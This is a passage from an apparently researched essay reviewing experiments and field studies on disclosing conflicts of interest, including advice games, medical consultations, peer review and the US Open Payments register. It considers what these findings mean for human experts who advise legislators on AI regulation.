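Practice might also teach listeners how to respond to disclosure. Koch and Schmidt examined whether experience and reputation change its effect, and Loewenstein and colleagues think the results suggest that people can learn to react properly over many rounds of feedback. Feedback was much briefer in the earlier games. In the jar game, estimators learned the true values in the last three rounds and did not improve, although Cain warns against reading much into so few rounds. Loewenstein and colleagues doubt that feedback would help in most real situations, because bias is hard to identify and people get few chances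 to learn.

Reputation did not prevent the harm in Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*. Advisers valued two jars of coins for a listener who had to choose one. Listeners picked one of two advisers, partly based on one-to-five-star ratings from earlier rounds. An adviser earned 75 cents for being picked and 50 cents more if the listener then chose jar A. Advisers showed no bias towards jar A when listeners did not know about this bonus, but when listeners did know, advisers valued the same jar about 52 cents higher when it was jar A than when it was jar B. Listeners who knew about the bonus did not rate advisers significantly lower, and for any given pair of valuations they were more likely to choose jar A than listeners who did not know.

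Deck and Tracy conclude that reputation can control a conflict of interest and that disclosure can undo that effect. But each version of the game had only 18 advisers, and the bias was small compared with the jars, which were worth about $18. They also note that most of an adviser's income came from being picked, and that listeners later got a rough indication of what the other jar had been worth. An adviser on AI with valuable shares could have far more to gain from a law than from being consulted again. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that reputation would keep such an adviser honest if nobody disclosed the shares.

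*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found, in a series of studies with money at stake, that disclosure reduced bias when advisers thought the norm in that setting was to put clients first, and increased it when they thought the norm was to put themselves first. Disclosure made advisers more conscious of whichever norm they perceived. Students in a guessing game have no profession or clients, so they can easily treat exaggeration as part of the game. A scientist whom a committee asks for an impartial assessment may react to disclosure quite differently from a lobbyist, even if both own the same shares.

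Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that the experiments in which disclosure helps are often unrealistic, because they make it too obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real advisers can usually believe what they say. Church and Kuang's results therefore call for caution, since their advisers knew that any number above 50 was false. But obvious lying can't fully explain why disclosure helped, because in Sah and Loewenstein's first dot game, advisers knew the exact answer, listeners knew that they knew it, and disclosure still made the advice much worse.

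### Advisers who can refuse the conflict

In all of these games, the experimenter imposed the conflict, but real advisers often choose theirs by buying shares or accepting equity from an employer. Sah and Loewenstein's other two experiments gave advisers that choice. Advisers in the dot game could refuse the conflict and earn $5 if the listener guessed correctly, or accept it and earn $10 if the listener guessed at least 100 dots too high.

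In the first of these experiments, with 101 pairs, 63% of advisers accepted the conflict when it would stay hidden, but only 33% did when they would have to disclose it. Average advice was 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 dots too high with it. Disclosure also made listeners more than twice as likely to guess correctly and raised their average earnings from $0.71 to $1.73. Advisers who refused the conflict earned less on average than those who accepted it ($1.79 versus $3.33), and most of those who refused gave an ethical reason.

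The second experiment recruited 248 university alumni as advisers and added a version in which disclosure was voluntary:

| | No disclosure | Compulsory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 39% | 16% | 24% |
| Average overstatement, all advisers | 57 dots | 23 dots | 32 dots |
| Average overstatement, those who accepted | 144 dots | 146 dots | 136 dots |
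| Listener's average earnings | $1.49 | $2.53 | $2.59 |

Disclosure barely changed the advice of advisers who kept the conflict. Advisers who refused the conflict were accurate to within a dot on average, with or without disclosure. Nearly all of the improvement in advice came from more advisers refusing the conflict.

Disclosure therefore encourages divestment by giving advisers a reason to give up interests they would rather not announce. Listeners then benefit without having to work out how much to discount the advice. Disclosure also helped listeners decide whom to trust. Those who could see which advisers had refused the conflict trusted them more than the advisers who had accepted it. Without that information, listeners trusted both groups about equally, even though the advisers who had accepted the conflict gave far worse advice.

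The results are also somewhat reassuring about moral licensing. Among advisers who chose the conflict, those who had to disclose it did not exaggerate significantly more than those who could hide it. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that it is harder to feel honest about a conflict you could have avoided. If so, the finding that disclosure makes advice worse may not apply to an adviser who bought AI shares voluntarily. But only 17 advisers in one experiment and 14 in the other accepted a conflict they had to disclose, and people willing to do that may have been unusually shameless.

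Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as compulsory disclosure, but under favourable conditions. The experimenters told listeners when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, and advisers knew this would happen. Every adviser who had refused the conflict said so, which made silence suspicious. Legislators get no such notice when an expert doesn't mention owning shares. Sah and Loewenstein note that film studios earn more from a weak film by withholding it from reviewers, because some of the audience doesn't infer that the film is weak. They think compulsory disclosure may be better where listeners are likely to overlook an adviser's silence.

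In a Carnegie Mellon University press release, which Medical Xpress republished as *Nothing to declare* (2014), Loewenstein called disclosure "self-calibrating". A doctor won't think a free pen is worth the embarrassment of declaring it. A larger gift is more tempting, but declaring it does more damage to the doctor's reputation. This argument is less convincing when very large sums are involved. In the game, refusing the conflict cost advisers a dollar or two. The founder of an AI company might have to give up a fortune, and the embarrassment of disclosing the shares would not grow in proportion. Disclosure is therefore more likely to persuade an adviser to sell a modest holding than a founder to sell a company.

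Advisers may also keep the interest and avoid having to disclose it. Cain's dissertation warns that a disclosure requirement can motivate people to stay just outside the conditions that trigger it, even at some expense, as some insurance agents have done. An adviser who moves shares into a family trust that the form doesn't cover has nothing to declare. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) calls for policy to shift from revealing conflicts to resolving them.

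### Bias after the incentive ends

In these experiments, the advisers who refused a conflict of interest did so before they gave any advice. Someone who sells AI shares after holding them for years is in a different position, because owning the shares may already have affected their beliefs.

The private estimates in the earlier games give some evidence on this. In the jar game, conflicted advisers privately valued the jars about $1.20 higher than unconflicted advisers did. Cain suggests that some may have come to believe their own exaggerations, perhaps to feel less guilty, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In the house study, advisers who recommended $255,000 privately estimated $204,000, about the same as unconflicted advisers did. Almost all of the bias was in what advisers said. If real advisers behaved this way, selling their shares would remove their reason to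 exaggerate, and they could still report their honest estimates.

People who advise legislators on AI may be less likely than the advisers in these experiments to keep an accurate private opinion. The games lasted less than an afternoon, and advisers earned extra money for accurate private estimates. Someone who argues for or against AI regulation for years gets no such reward for keeping a separate, more honest opinion. It is also easier to deceive oneself about the probability of an AI disaster than about house prices.

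In *Persistent Bias in Advice-Giving*, Chen and Gesche offered some advisers a one-off bonus for recommending a risky investment. After the bonus ended, those advisers were still more likely than advisers who had never been offered it to recommend that investment to a new client and to choose it for themselves. In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy and co-authors varied when advisers learned about a commission. The commission distorted recommendations more when advisers learned about it before evaluating the investments than when they learned about it afterwards, apparently because advisers who had already formed an honest opinion found it harder to talk themselves out of it.

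These results suggest that the timing of a divestment matters. Selling the shares can protect the engineer's whole judgement if the sale comes before the engineer studies how many tests a law should require. If the engineer instead decides on four tests while holding the shares and then sells them, the engineer no longer gains from recommending four but may still sincerely believe four is right. The advice would then still be biased, and a senator would be wrong to stop discounting it.

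The order of events can also favour an adviser. Someone who argued publicly for strict testing before founding a testing company did not form that opinion because of the shares, although owning them may have made the opinion harder to abandon. A legislator who learns that an adviser has divested should therefore also ask when the adviser first held the view and whether a written record of it predates the stake.

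## Experiments and surveys on people who receive disclosed advice

In the jar and house games, disclosure changed both the advice and the listeners' response to it, so it is hard to judge the listeners separately. Other researchers have kept the advice the same, or nearly the same, and varied what people learned about the adviser's interest. Unlike the senator in the cheap-talk model, these listeners don't all discount the advice by about the right amount. Some discount it, though not always sensibly. Others follow it more often, trust the adviser more, or respond as if they had been told nothing.

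### Following advice people don't trust

For the first experiment in *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 members of the public at a truck parked in Pittsburgh, half as advisers and half as choosers. Each chooser picked one of two lotteries and then rolled a die for a small prize. Lottery A was clearly better, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Its best prize was a $20 Amazon voucher, while no prize in lottery B was worth more than about $5. Choosers saw the full list of prizes, so they could ignore the adviser without losing anything.

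Some advisers earned a roll of the die whichever lottery the chooser picked, and 93% of them recommended A. The others earned a roll only if the chooser picked B. Among these, 77% of those who kept quiet about the incentive recommended B, compared with 88% of those who had to disclose it, a difference that could have been due to chance. Advisers who disclosed wrote out a statement that they would get nothing if the chooser picked A. The chooser read it and decided while the adviser watched.

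When the adviser recommended B, 53% of choosers took it if they didn't know about the conflict and 81% took it if they did. The increase didn't come from greater trust, since disclosure lowered choosers' belief that the adviser had put the choosers' interests first from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale. Choosers were also less pleased with their choice after disclosure, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, because an adviser who discloses a stake in B seems, like a beggar, to be asking for a favour that is hard to refuse face to face.

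Several variations gave the same result. The table shows how many choosers took the worse lottery when their adviser recommended it.

| Version of the experiment | Conflict hidden | Adviser disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Original prizes | 53% | 81% |
| Larger prizes, up to a $50 voucher | 36% | 82% |
| Adviser knew about a prize the chooser couldn't see | 64% | 87% |
| Choice made in front of the adviser | 28% | 88% |
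| Same choosers, after a chance to reconsider alone | 28% | 50% |
| Choice made after the adviser had left | 15% | 59% |

Larger prizes made choosers more careful when they didn't know about the conflict, but made no difference when the adviser disclosed it. Even the larger prizes were tiny compared with the stakes of a statute. Choosers who gave way to an adviser also gave up their own prize, whereas a legislator who gives way mostly gives up something that belongs to other people, which might make it easier to do.

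The choosers may have picked B out of kindness, since it meant that both people won something. Sah and colleagues tested this by giving choosers the same facts in a different way.

### What takes the pressure off

In their third experiment, some choosers learned about the adviser's incentive from a note on the back of their own instructions, which asked them not to mention it. Of these choosers, 52% followed a recommendation to take B, compared with 84% of those whose adviser disclosed the incentive in person. Both groups could help the adviser equally and trusted the adviser about equally, so neither kindness nor trust explains the gap.

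The fourth experiment varied what the adviser knew. When the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, 92% of choosers followed the bad advice. The share was 72% when a note disclosed the conflict and said the adviser knew about the note, and 47% when the note said the adviser did not know that the chooser knew. Choosers in the last group could refuse without appearing to reject the adviser personally.

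These notes helped less than the comparison with personal disclosure suggests. In the first experiment, 53% of choosers followed advice to take the worse lottery when nothing was disclosed. About as many, 52% and 47%, did so after reading a private note, even though they could see that the other lottery was better. The comparison is rough because the prizes differed slightly between experiments, but disclosure by a third party seems to have removed the harm that personal disclosure does without adding much protection.

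Privacy also helped only partly. Many choosers changed their minds once the adviser had gone, but disclosure still roughly quadrupled compliance among those who made their only choice alone. One possible reason is that advisers in that experiment would eventually learn the choice, because they received a $5 voucher by email if the chooser had picked B.

Sah and colleagues recommend that someone other than the adviser disclose the conflict, that people not make important decisions in front of the adviser, and that they have an impersonal way to say no. The researchers still think policy should focus on reducing conflicts.

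### Fear of implying distrust

A senator is unlikely to feel sorry for the founder of an AI company who might miss a profit. But in *Insinuation anxiety* (2019), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain describe a second kind of pressure that doesn't depend on pity. They use the title phrase for the worry that rejecting advice will signal to the adviser that you think they are biased. A patient could have many reasons for turning down a drug trial, but once the doctor has disclosed a referral fee, the refusal can look like an accusation.

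In one of their experiments, 785 people recruited online imagined being a patient and listened to a recording of a doctor. The doctor recommended either an early colonoscopy or surgery at a centre that he partly owned. Participants rated how much they worried that the doctor would think they considered him biased, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.28 with no disclosure and 2.73 when the doctor disclosed his financial interest. It was 2.78 when participants also knew that the law required the disclosure, so knowing about the legal duty did not reduce their worry. When a receptionist gave them the same information on a sheet of paper, the average was 2.54.

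Another experiment, with 485 university alumni, compared a small conflict with a larger one. The doctor needed patients for a study that would help his career, and said either that plenty of other patients were eligible or that he was only a few short. Trust fell about equally in both versions. This is weak evidence that listeners ignore the size of an interest, because a separate group rated the two conflicts similarly, at 5.4 and 5.8 on a seven-point scale. The difference between them is much smaller than the difference between a few hundred dollars of Nvidia stock and a founder's stake in an AI laboratory.

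In two of the three experiments with imagined consultations, disclosure made people less willing to follow the advice, and in the third it had no clear effect. People may underestimate how awkward refusing will feel, so the researchers also ran a face-to-face experiment.

In an experiment on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island, a man offered 253 passengers $5 to fill in a short survey. Afterwards they could take the $5 or enter a lottery that paid between nothing and $10, with an average of $4.72. He earned 50 cents whenever someone chose the lottery. Without a recommendation, 8% of passengers chose it. When he recommended it, 20% did. When he recommended it and disclosed his bonus, 42% did, although they trusted him less. To test whether a longer conversation alone would raise the figure, he told another group that the lottery carried some risk, and 17% of them chose it.

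The ferry result has become a standard example of disclosure backfiring, but it has weaknesses. Following the advice cost passengers an average of 28 cents. The whole effect came from women, 47% of whom chose the lottery after the disclosure, compared with 15% without it. Among men, 29% chose it after the disclosure and 32% without it. The researchers hadn't predicted this difference and suggest that women may have expected more from the man or seen him as having more authority. Passengers reported only slightly more anxiety about implying distrust after the disclosure, and the increase could have been due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that disclosure can increase compliance in a real conversation, but weaker evidence about the cause.

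### Disclosure as a credential

Disclosure rules aim to lower trust, but Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that disclosure raised it in one field study and five experiments on blogs. Readers who saw that a company had paid for a post trusted the blogger more than readers who saw no such statement, and also thought better of the recommendation and the company.

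In several of the experiments, readers aged 18 to 24 saw a blog post about making a small apartment look bigger, which praised an apartment-finding website. Some saw a version that said in large bold type that the website had paid for the review. These readers were more likely to say they would take the blogger's advice, mainly because they thought she knew more. Fewer than half could recall the disclosure afterwards. It seems to have worked as a vague sign of professional standing rather than as a warning. When the researchers asked readers to write down what they thought about the disclosure, much of the increase disappeared, but the post was often still at least as persuasive as it was without a disclosure.

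In 2016, Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel reported something similar among cancer patients. They studied transcripts of more than 250 consultations at four US veterans' hospitals, in which surgeons told men they had localised prostate cancer. Surgery and radiation were both reasonable treatments. Some surgeons volunteered that, as surgeons, they were biased towards surgery. Six months later, 71% of patients who had heard this had chosen surgery, compared with 26% of the others, though the two groups had shown similar preferences before the consultation.

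Surgeons might mention their bias more often to patients they consider good candidates for an operation, so the researchers also ran a randomized experiment. About 450 men watched an actor play the surgeon, and 74% of those who heard the disclosure chose surgery, compared with 65% of those who didn't. This nine-point gap is much smaller than the 45-point gap in the hospitals, and selection probably explains a good part of the difference. Still, the direction was the same, and men who heard the disclosure trusted the surgeon's expertise more.

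The actor's script helps to explain why. After mentioning his bias, he added that he knew more about surgery than about radiation, so he presented a qualification along with his conflict. Many AI advisers can't avoid doing the same. A founder who tells a committee that she runs a company that tests AI models discloses both her conflict and the expertise she was invited for. Owning shares is a weaker sign of expertise, because anyone can buy stock in a chip maker without knowing how chips work. Even so, Sah and colleagues suggest that a client may assume an adviser who has invested in a fund knows that fund well.

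### Marking down good evidence

Doctors who read research do not always respond so favorably to a declared interest. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 replied. The summaries each doctor read covered three drugs. The researchers randomly varied the quality of each trial and the funding disclosure. The summary either did not mention funding, reported a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, or reported a grant from a drug company for which the lead author was also a consultant.

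The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones. According to Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?*, the odds of a higher score were nearly eight times greater for the strongest trials than for the weakest on rigour, and nearly five times greater on willingness to prescribe. Funding had a smaller effect. For trials of the same quality, the odds of a higher score for rigour, confidence or willingness to prescribe were roughly twice as great with NIH funding as with company funding.

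Company funding lowered the doctors' opinion of strong trials about as much as of weak ones, Aaron Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012). The doctors seem to have distrusted the strong trials too much, since a discount that suits a weak trial should be too large for a strong one. A sponsor has less room to shape the result of a trial that counts heart attacks and deaths, and in which neither doctors nor patients know who gets the drug, than of a loosely run trial that measures only cholesterol.

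The New England Journal of Medicine's editor, Jeffrey Drazen, took roughly this view in an editorial titled "Believe the Data". He argued that readers should judge a trial by its design, data and reporting, not by who paid for it. But readers can't see everything that matters. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that companies have withheld data, left unfavourable trials unpublished and hired ghostwriters. If a company runs three careful trials and publishes only the one it likes, the careful design of that trial doesn't make up for the missing results. It is then rational for readers to discount even excellent work somewhat, though the post adds that nobody knows by how much.

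Data on real trials don't settle the size either. Scientific American cites an analysis by Ridker and Torres of heart trials in three leading journals. The newer treatment came out ahead in 67% of trials with only commercial funding and 49% of those with only non-profit funding. The gap could reflect bias, but companies might also choose to test drugs that are more likely to work. The doctors may also have preferred NIH-funded trials to company-funded ones partly because NIH money is hard to win. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also rated company-funded trials below trials with no stated funder.

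The Incidental Economist's post on the paper is also an unintended test of how a reader responds to disclosure. Three of the paper's nine authors had reported payments from drug companies or their trade association for speaking or for work on data. The post's writer looked this up and decided it didn't make the study less credible.

Similar experiments have produced conflicting results. *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* found that readers of a British medical journal thought an article on shingles was less believable when its authors declared that they worked for a drug company. But *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomized trial among Dutch psychiatrists, found that naming an industry funder made no difference to how reliable or relevant they thought a study of a fictional drug was, despite their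 critical attitudes towards the industry. Disclosure also made little difference to general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*. Kesselheim's experiment alone therefore doesn't show that experts generally overreact to industry funding.

### Reviewers and patients who did not react

The largest test of expert readers, *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019), followed 838 peer reviewers as they assessed 1,480 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* over nearly four years. These specialists have the time and training to correct for a conflict of interest. The study randomly varied whether reviewers received the authors' full conflict of interest declarations.

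Reviewers who saw authors' conflict-of-interest declarations gave an average score of 2.74 out of 5 for overall quality, on a scale starting at 1, and those who didn't gave 2.70. For manuscripts whose authors had a conflict, the averages were 2.96 with the declarations and 2.85 without them. Neither difference was statistically significant, and in both cases scores were higher with the declarations, whereas an effective warning would have lowered them. The declarations made no difference to the seven other ratings either.

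Reviewers said that conflicts of interest were important and believed that they could correct for them. John and colleagues therefore asked them to estimate the score they would have given the manuscript if they had been in the other group. The imagined scores averaged 2.67 and the real ones 2.69. So the reviewers expected to correct for conflicts in general, but could not identify a correction for the particular manuscript they reviewed.

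This shows that expert readers can receive a disclosure, consider it important and still not act on it. Their scores may nonetheless have been right, since the conflicted manuscripts may have been as good as they looked. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019) gives a likely reason that reviewers didn't act, which is that they had no clear guidelines on how a conflict should affect their assessment. A reviewer who learned who had paid the authors had no instructions on whether to take off half a point, for example, or ask for the data.

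Another possible reason is that the peer reviewers had a whole manuscript to judge. Kesselheim's doctors read a short summary, so one sentence about funding was a large part of what they knew. The blog readers also had plenty of other information to consider. If this explanation is right, a declaration will have the least effect on the people who read the most about the subject.

*Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) also tested disclosure under good conditions for patients to use it. The trial included 1,903 patients at a large American hospital who had appointments with doctors who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the past year. Some patients received an ordinary reminder letter, while others received one that also disclosed the payments, with or without an explanation of the possible risks and benefits.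 Because the disclosure came from the hospital before the appointment, and patients could read it at home, it avoided most of the social pressure in the lottery experiments.

Patients learned from the letters. After the appointment, 68% of eligible patients completed a survey. Among those who had received a disclosure, 57% knew about their doctor's financial ties. But they trusted the doctor and the hospital no less than the comparison group did, and they were no more likely to cancel or miss the appointment. Explaining the risks made no difference. Only 6% of patients who remembered the letter said it had affected their opinion of the doctor.

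The patients may have had good reasons. A doctor with industry ties can still be the best specialist nearby, and finding another takes effort when you are ill. They may also have made an exception for someone they knew. In an older survey by Gibbons and co-authors, which Sah and colleagues cite, many patients readily accepted that conflicts could affect doctors in general, but few could imagine their own doctor being affected. Legislative staff could easily make the same exception for an expert who has answered their questions for years.

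### Advising against one's own interest

In most of the lottery and medical experiments, the recommendation served, or might have served, the adviser's interests. Sah and Feiler's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (2020) studied advisers who gave good advice and still had to disclose a conflict. Its six experiments included 1,766 people, who had enough information to see that the advice was good.

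Disclosure made people more inclined to switch to another adviser, even when the advice was demonstrably right for them. Sah and Feiler call this the disclosure penalty. They argue that people wonder both whether the conflict has affected the advice and what sort of person gets into such a position, and that good advice answers only the first question. The penalty shrank when the researchers told people that the conflict came from circumstances outside the adviser's control.

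An AI engineer whose employer pays everyone partly in shares might therefore lose less trust than one who bought the same shares privately, even though both have the same reason to favour the company. The difference in trust would come from how listeners judge the engineers' character and would have little to do with how reliable their advice is.

Disclosure can also raise trust when it reveals that the advice goes against the adviser's interest. Sah and Feiler describe an emergency doctor whose patient's father, a lawyer, demanded a neck scan for his daughter after a minor car accident. The doctor thought the radiation would do her more harm than good. He explained that by doing the scan he would be paid more, save time and avoid a threatened lawsuit. The father could not otherwise have known that the doctor was giving anything up. Sah and Feiler call the resulting gain in trust the altruistic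 signal. It works against the disclosure penalty, and either effect can be larger.

As in Krishna and Morgan's model, this works only if the listener knows which position serves the adviser's interest, and listeners may disagree about that. When OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory testing, a senator who sees regulation as a cost to AI companies may think the request goes against OpenAI's interest, while a senator who thinks the same rules would burden smaller rivals more may think it serves that interest. An adviser could also concede a minor clause to seem trustworthy on the clause that affects the value of their shares.

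Experiments on advisers who give up money bear only indirectly on unpaid roles. In Sah and Loewenstein's dot game, listeners trusted advisers more if they had refused a conflict of interest, and those advisers deserved the extra trust. In one of the *Insinuation anxiety* experiments, a doctor told some participants that he had nothing to gain from the trial he was recommending. Their average trust was 3.86, compared with 3.63 among those who heard nothing about his interests. They also worried less about offending him, but were no more likely to follow his advice.

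Those participants trusted the doctor more even though they had no way to check his statement. An adviser who takes a one-dollar salary and keeps a large shareholding can make a similar impression by truthfully saying "I'm not paid for this". The experiments did not include such an adviser, but listeners who don't ask about shares could easily treat the lack of a salary as proof that they have no reason to discount the advice.

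### Hearings and private briefings

The people who received advice in these experiments were members of the public, students, patients and doctors. None were legislators or legislative staff, so applying the results to a hearing requires some guesswork.

Social pressure is probably weaker in a hearing than it was in the ferry experiment. Senators outrank most witnesses, many enjoy showing distrust in public, and nobody expects them to decide on the spot, since a vote may be weeks or months away. A private briefing is more like the experiments. A junior staffer agrees or disagrees with an expert's proposed definition face to face, and may need the expert's help again next month. *Insinuation anxiety* cites research by Schwartz, Luce and Ariely on dental patients, who chose more expensive treatment the longer they had known their dentist. If staff respond the same way, an adviser's disclosure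 at the start of a meeting could make it harder for them to disagree. They would be freer to do so if a colleague told them about the adviser's shares beforehand and they settled the wording after the adviser had left.

Hearings seem more likely to make a conflict of interest look like a credential. The chair introduces witnesses by their job titles, and the audience hears the company's name once before several hours of other material. Like the blog readers, the senators may remember that the witness sounded important but forget that the witness had an interest. A staffer who receives long written testimony with a declaration attached is more like the journal reviewers, and may well do nothing with the declaration unless told how to use it.

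Hearing from several witnesses could help. Sah and colleagues argue that when people can easily compare disclosed opinions, they notice which ones come with a conflict and give more weight to the others. But Sah and Loewenstein found in 2015 that advisers gave more biased advice when they knew the listener might get a second opinion.

Excessive distrust would probably fall unevenly on witnesses with conflicts of interest. A senator who opposes a testing requirement has a convenient reason to dismiss data from a witness who owns a testing company, while a senator who supports the requirement has an incentive to overlook the conflict. Listeners' own ties may also affect whom they believe. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, psychiatrists who met drug company representatives or received company funding found the fictional drug trial more credible than their colleagues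 did. Legislators who take donations from AI companies or AI safety donors may likewise find witnesses from the same side easier to believe.

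## Public registers of payments to doctors

In those experiments, most of the patients and journal reviewers who learned about a conflict of interest did nothing with the information. The United States has tried disclosure on a much larger scale since 2014 with Open Payments, a public database of what drug and device companies pay doctors. Congress created it through the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, part of the Affordable Care Act of 2010.

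A register like this could work in three ways. Patients could look up their doctors and discount the advice they get. Doctors could refuse money or prescribe differently because they know the payments will become public. Or journalists, researchers and prosecutors could search the data for things patients would never find. There is almost no evidence that patients use the register to discount advice, and much better evidence for the other two effects.

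### What companies report

Drug and device makers and some purchasing groups, rather than doctors, report the payments to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal health agency. Under the yearly cycle described in CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026), companies record payments from January to December and submit them by the end of the following March. Doctors can then check their entries and dispute mistakes before CMS publishes the data by June 30.

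The records cover meals, travel, consulting fees, research money, and stakes that doctors or their immediate families hold in the reporting companies. According to CMS's *Data Collection*, companies must report any item above $13.82 in 2026, and smaller items if a recipient's total for the year exceeds $138.13. A patient can look up a doctor online for free and see who paid the doctor, how much and for what.

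CMS reports that the 2025 data contain 17.07 million records totaling $14.67 billion. According to PALTmed, an association for long-term care medicine, this includes $9.50 billion for research, $1.25 billion in ownership stakes and $3.92 billion in other payments, such as meals and fees.

CMS rarely punishes companies for bad records. In the 2025 fiscal year it sent nine warning letters, completed four audits and fined nobody. The law also exempts companies with no products on the market, so a doctor's investment in a start-up may not appear, as *Evaluating Open Payments* (Kanter and Loewenstein, 2019) points out.

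### Patients rarely look

In a survey of 1,005 US residents for *Towards Patient-Centered Conflicts of Interest Policy*, 63.5% said it was somewhat or very important to know whether a doctor had accepted benefits such as company dinners or lecture fees.

Few patients check whether their doctor has taken money from industry. Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of the public disclosure of industry payments information on patients*, surveyed 2,180 adults around the time of the first data release in 2014 and again two years later. Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont had already published payments under their own laws, so their residents served as a comparison group. By 2016, 13% of respondents knew that the information was public, but only 3% knew whether their own doctor had taken money, and the release had not increased that share. An earlier survey found that 1.5% of people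 had used the database.

The release seemed to raise awareness that the data existed by 9.6 percentage points relative to the comparison states. But awareness rose by only about three points in the states where the data were new, and most of the difference came from a fall in the comparison states.

Kanter and Loewenstein doubt that patients would benefit much from looking up payments to their doctors. A patient who finds a payment has no obvious next step, since changing doctors is a nuisance and ignoring medical advice can be dangerous. Some might take the payment as a sign of the doctor's prominence, much as blog readers took sponsorship as a sign of expertise.

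### Lower trust in paid and unpaid doctors

In *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) used the same surveys to study trust among 1,388 people who had kept the same doctor. Respondents rated five statements, such as "My doctor is extremely thorough and careful", for a total score from 5 to 25. Trust in one's own doctor started at 20.5 and fell by 0.56 points, or 2.7%, relative to the comparison states. Trust in the medical profession started lower and fell by 0.35 points.

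These declines in trust are small, but they seem to have affected doctors who took no money as well as those who did. About 65% of respondents saw a doctor who had received payments, but only about 3% knew whether their own doctor had. The rest could hardly have lowered their trust only in doctors who took money. Kanter and colleagues suspect that news coverage of very large payments made people warier of doctors in general, although the median annual payment in 2015 was only $201.

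If so, the register lowered trust without making it more warranted. The evidence for this spillover is indirect, because it is inferred from patients' ignorance of the payments rather than from a separate measurement of trust in unpaid doctors. The comparison group had only 144 people, and in the Northeast the decline could have been due to chance. In the randomized trial by Rose, Sah and colleagues, letters about a doctor's payments didn't lower trust. Vague news about the profession may lower trust more than specific facts about a doctor the patient already knows.

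Patients who believed that their doctor had taken no industry money scored 1.56 points higher on trust than patients who didn't know. Very few patients believed this, and some may have done so because they already trusted the doctor. Still, the result gives doctors who take no industry money some reason to advertise that fact, as Kanter and colleagues suggest.

### What doctors kept accepting

The register's totals can't show whether disclosure discouraged payments. Non-research payments grew from $3.12 billion in 2018 to $3.92 billion in 2025, but CMS added nurse practitioners and physician assistants to the register in 2021, and prices rose too.

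Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, compared Massachusetts and Minnesota with neighbouring states that had no disclosure law of their own. They looked at meals and travel that four large drug companies paid for between 2012 and 2019. After the federal law took effect, the number of doctors accepting meals fell by nearly 900 a year in the average neighbouring state, relative to Massachusetts or Minnesota. Travel payments, which are rarer and larger, showed no clear change. Each comparison uses only 16 yearly figures. The data from before the federal law came from reports that companies had made under legal settlements, so these payments weren't fully secret even then.

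By contrast, *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* associated public disclosure with more payments, mostly for food and drink, but with a lower median value. It found no differential change in research payments.

Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021), in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, found no significant average change in payments when the data went online. They tracked $100 million in payments from 16 diabetes brands to 50,000 doctors over 29 months. Payments may have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed more. But companies had started recording payments for the register a year before publication, and the study would not count cuts made at that point as a response to publication.

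Kanter and Loewenstein offer two reasons why publicity could increase payments. Doctors who see what companies pay their colleagues may feel entitled to the same, as seems to have happened with executives' salaries, and the companies can use the data to improve their marketing.

The fall in meals but not travel fits Loewenstein's argument that people give up only the benefits that aren't worth the embarrassment.

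### Changes in prescribing

Studies of payment disclosure can measure doctors' advice by counting prescriptions. The earliest of these studies looked at laws that Maine and West Virginia passed in 2004. According to Medical Economics, Genevieve Pham-Kanter and her co-authors compared prescribing in each state with prescribing in two states that had no such law. They found small effects or none. But these laws required disclosure to officials, not the public, as RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, notes, so doctors had less reason to worry about their reputations.

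Massachusetts introduced public disclosure in 2009, and two teams studied the result. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) used one large insurer's claims to compare doctors in counties on either side of the state border. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* (Chao and Larkin, 2022) used retail prescriptions by 5,730 doctors in five states.

*Impact of the Affordable Care Act's physician payments sunshine act* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studied the federal law, using doctors in Massachusetts and Vermont as the comparison group. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the law's extension to nurse practitioners and physician assistants, with doctors as the comparison group.

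| Law | Study | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Maine, 2004 | Pham-Kanter and co-authors | Brand-name statins down 0.8 points against New Hampshire and 5.3 against Rhode Island |
| West Virginia, 2004 | Pham-Kanter and co-authors | Little or none |
| Massachusetts, 2009 | Guo and colleagues | Brand-name statins down 46–54%, antidepressants 50–56%, antipsychotics 31–32% |
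| Massachusetts, 2009 | Chao and Larkin | Marketed drugs down about 4% |
| Federal law | Li, Wu and colleagues | New brand-name statin prescriptions down 7% |
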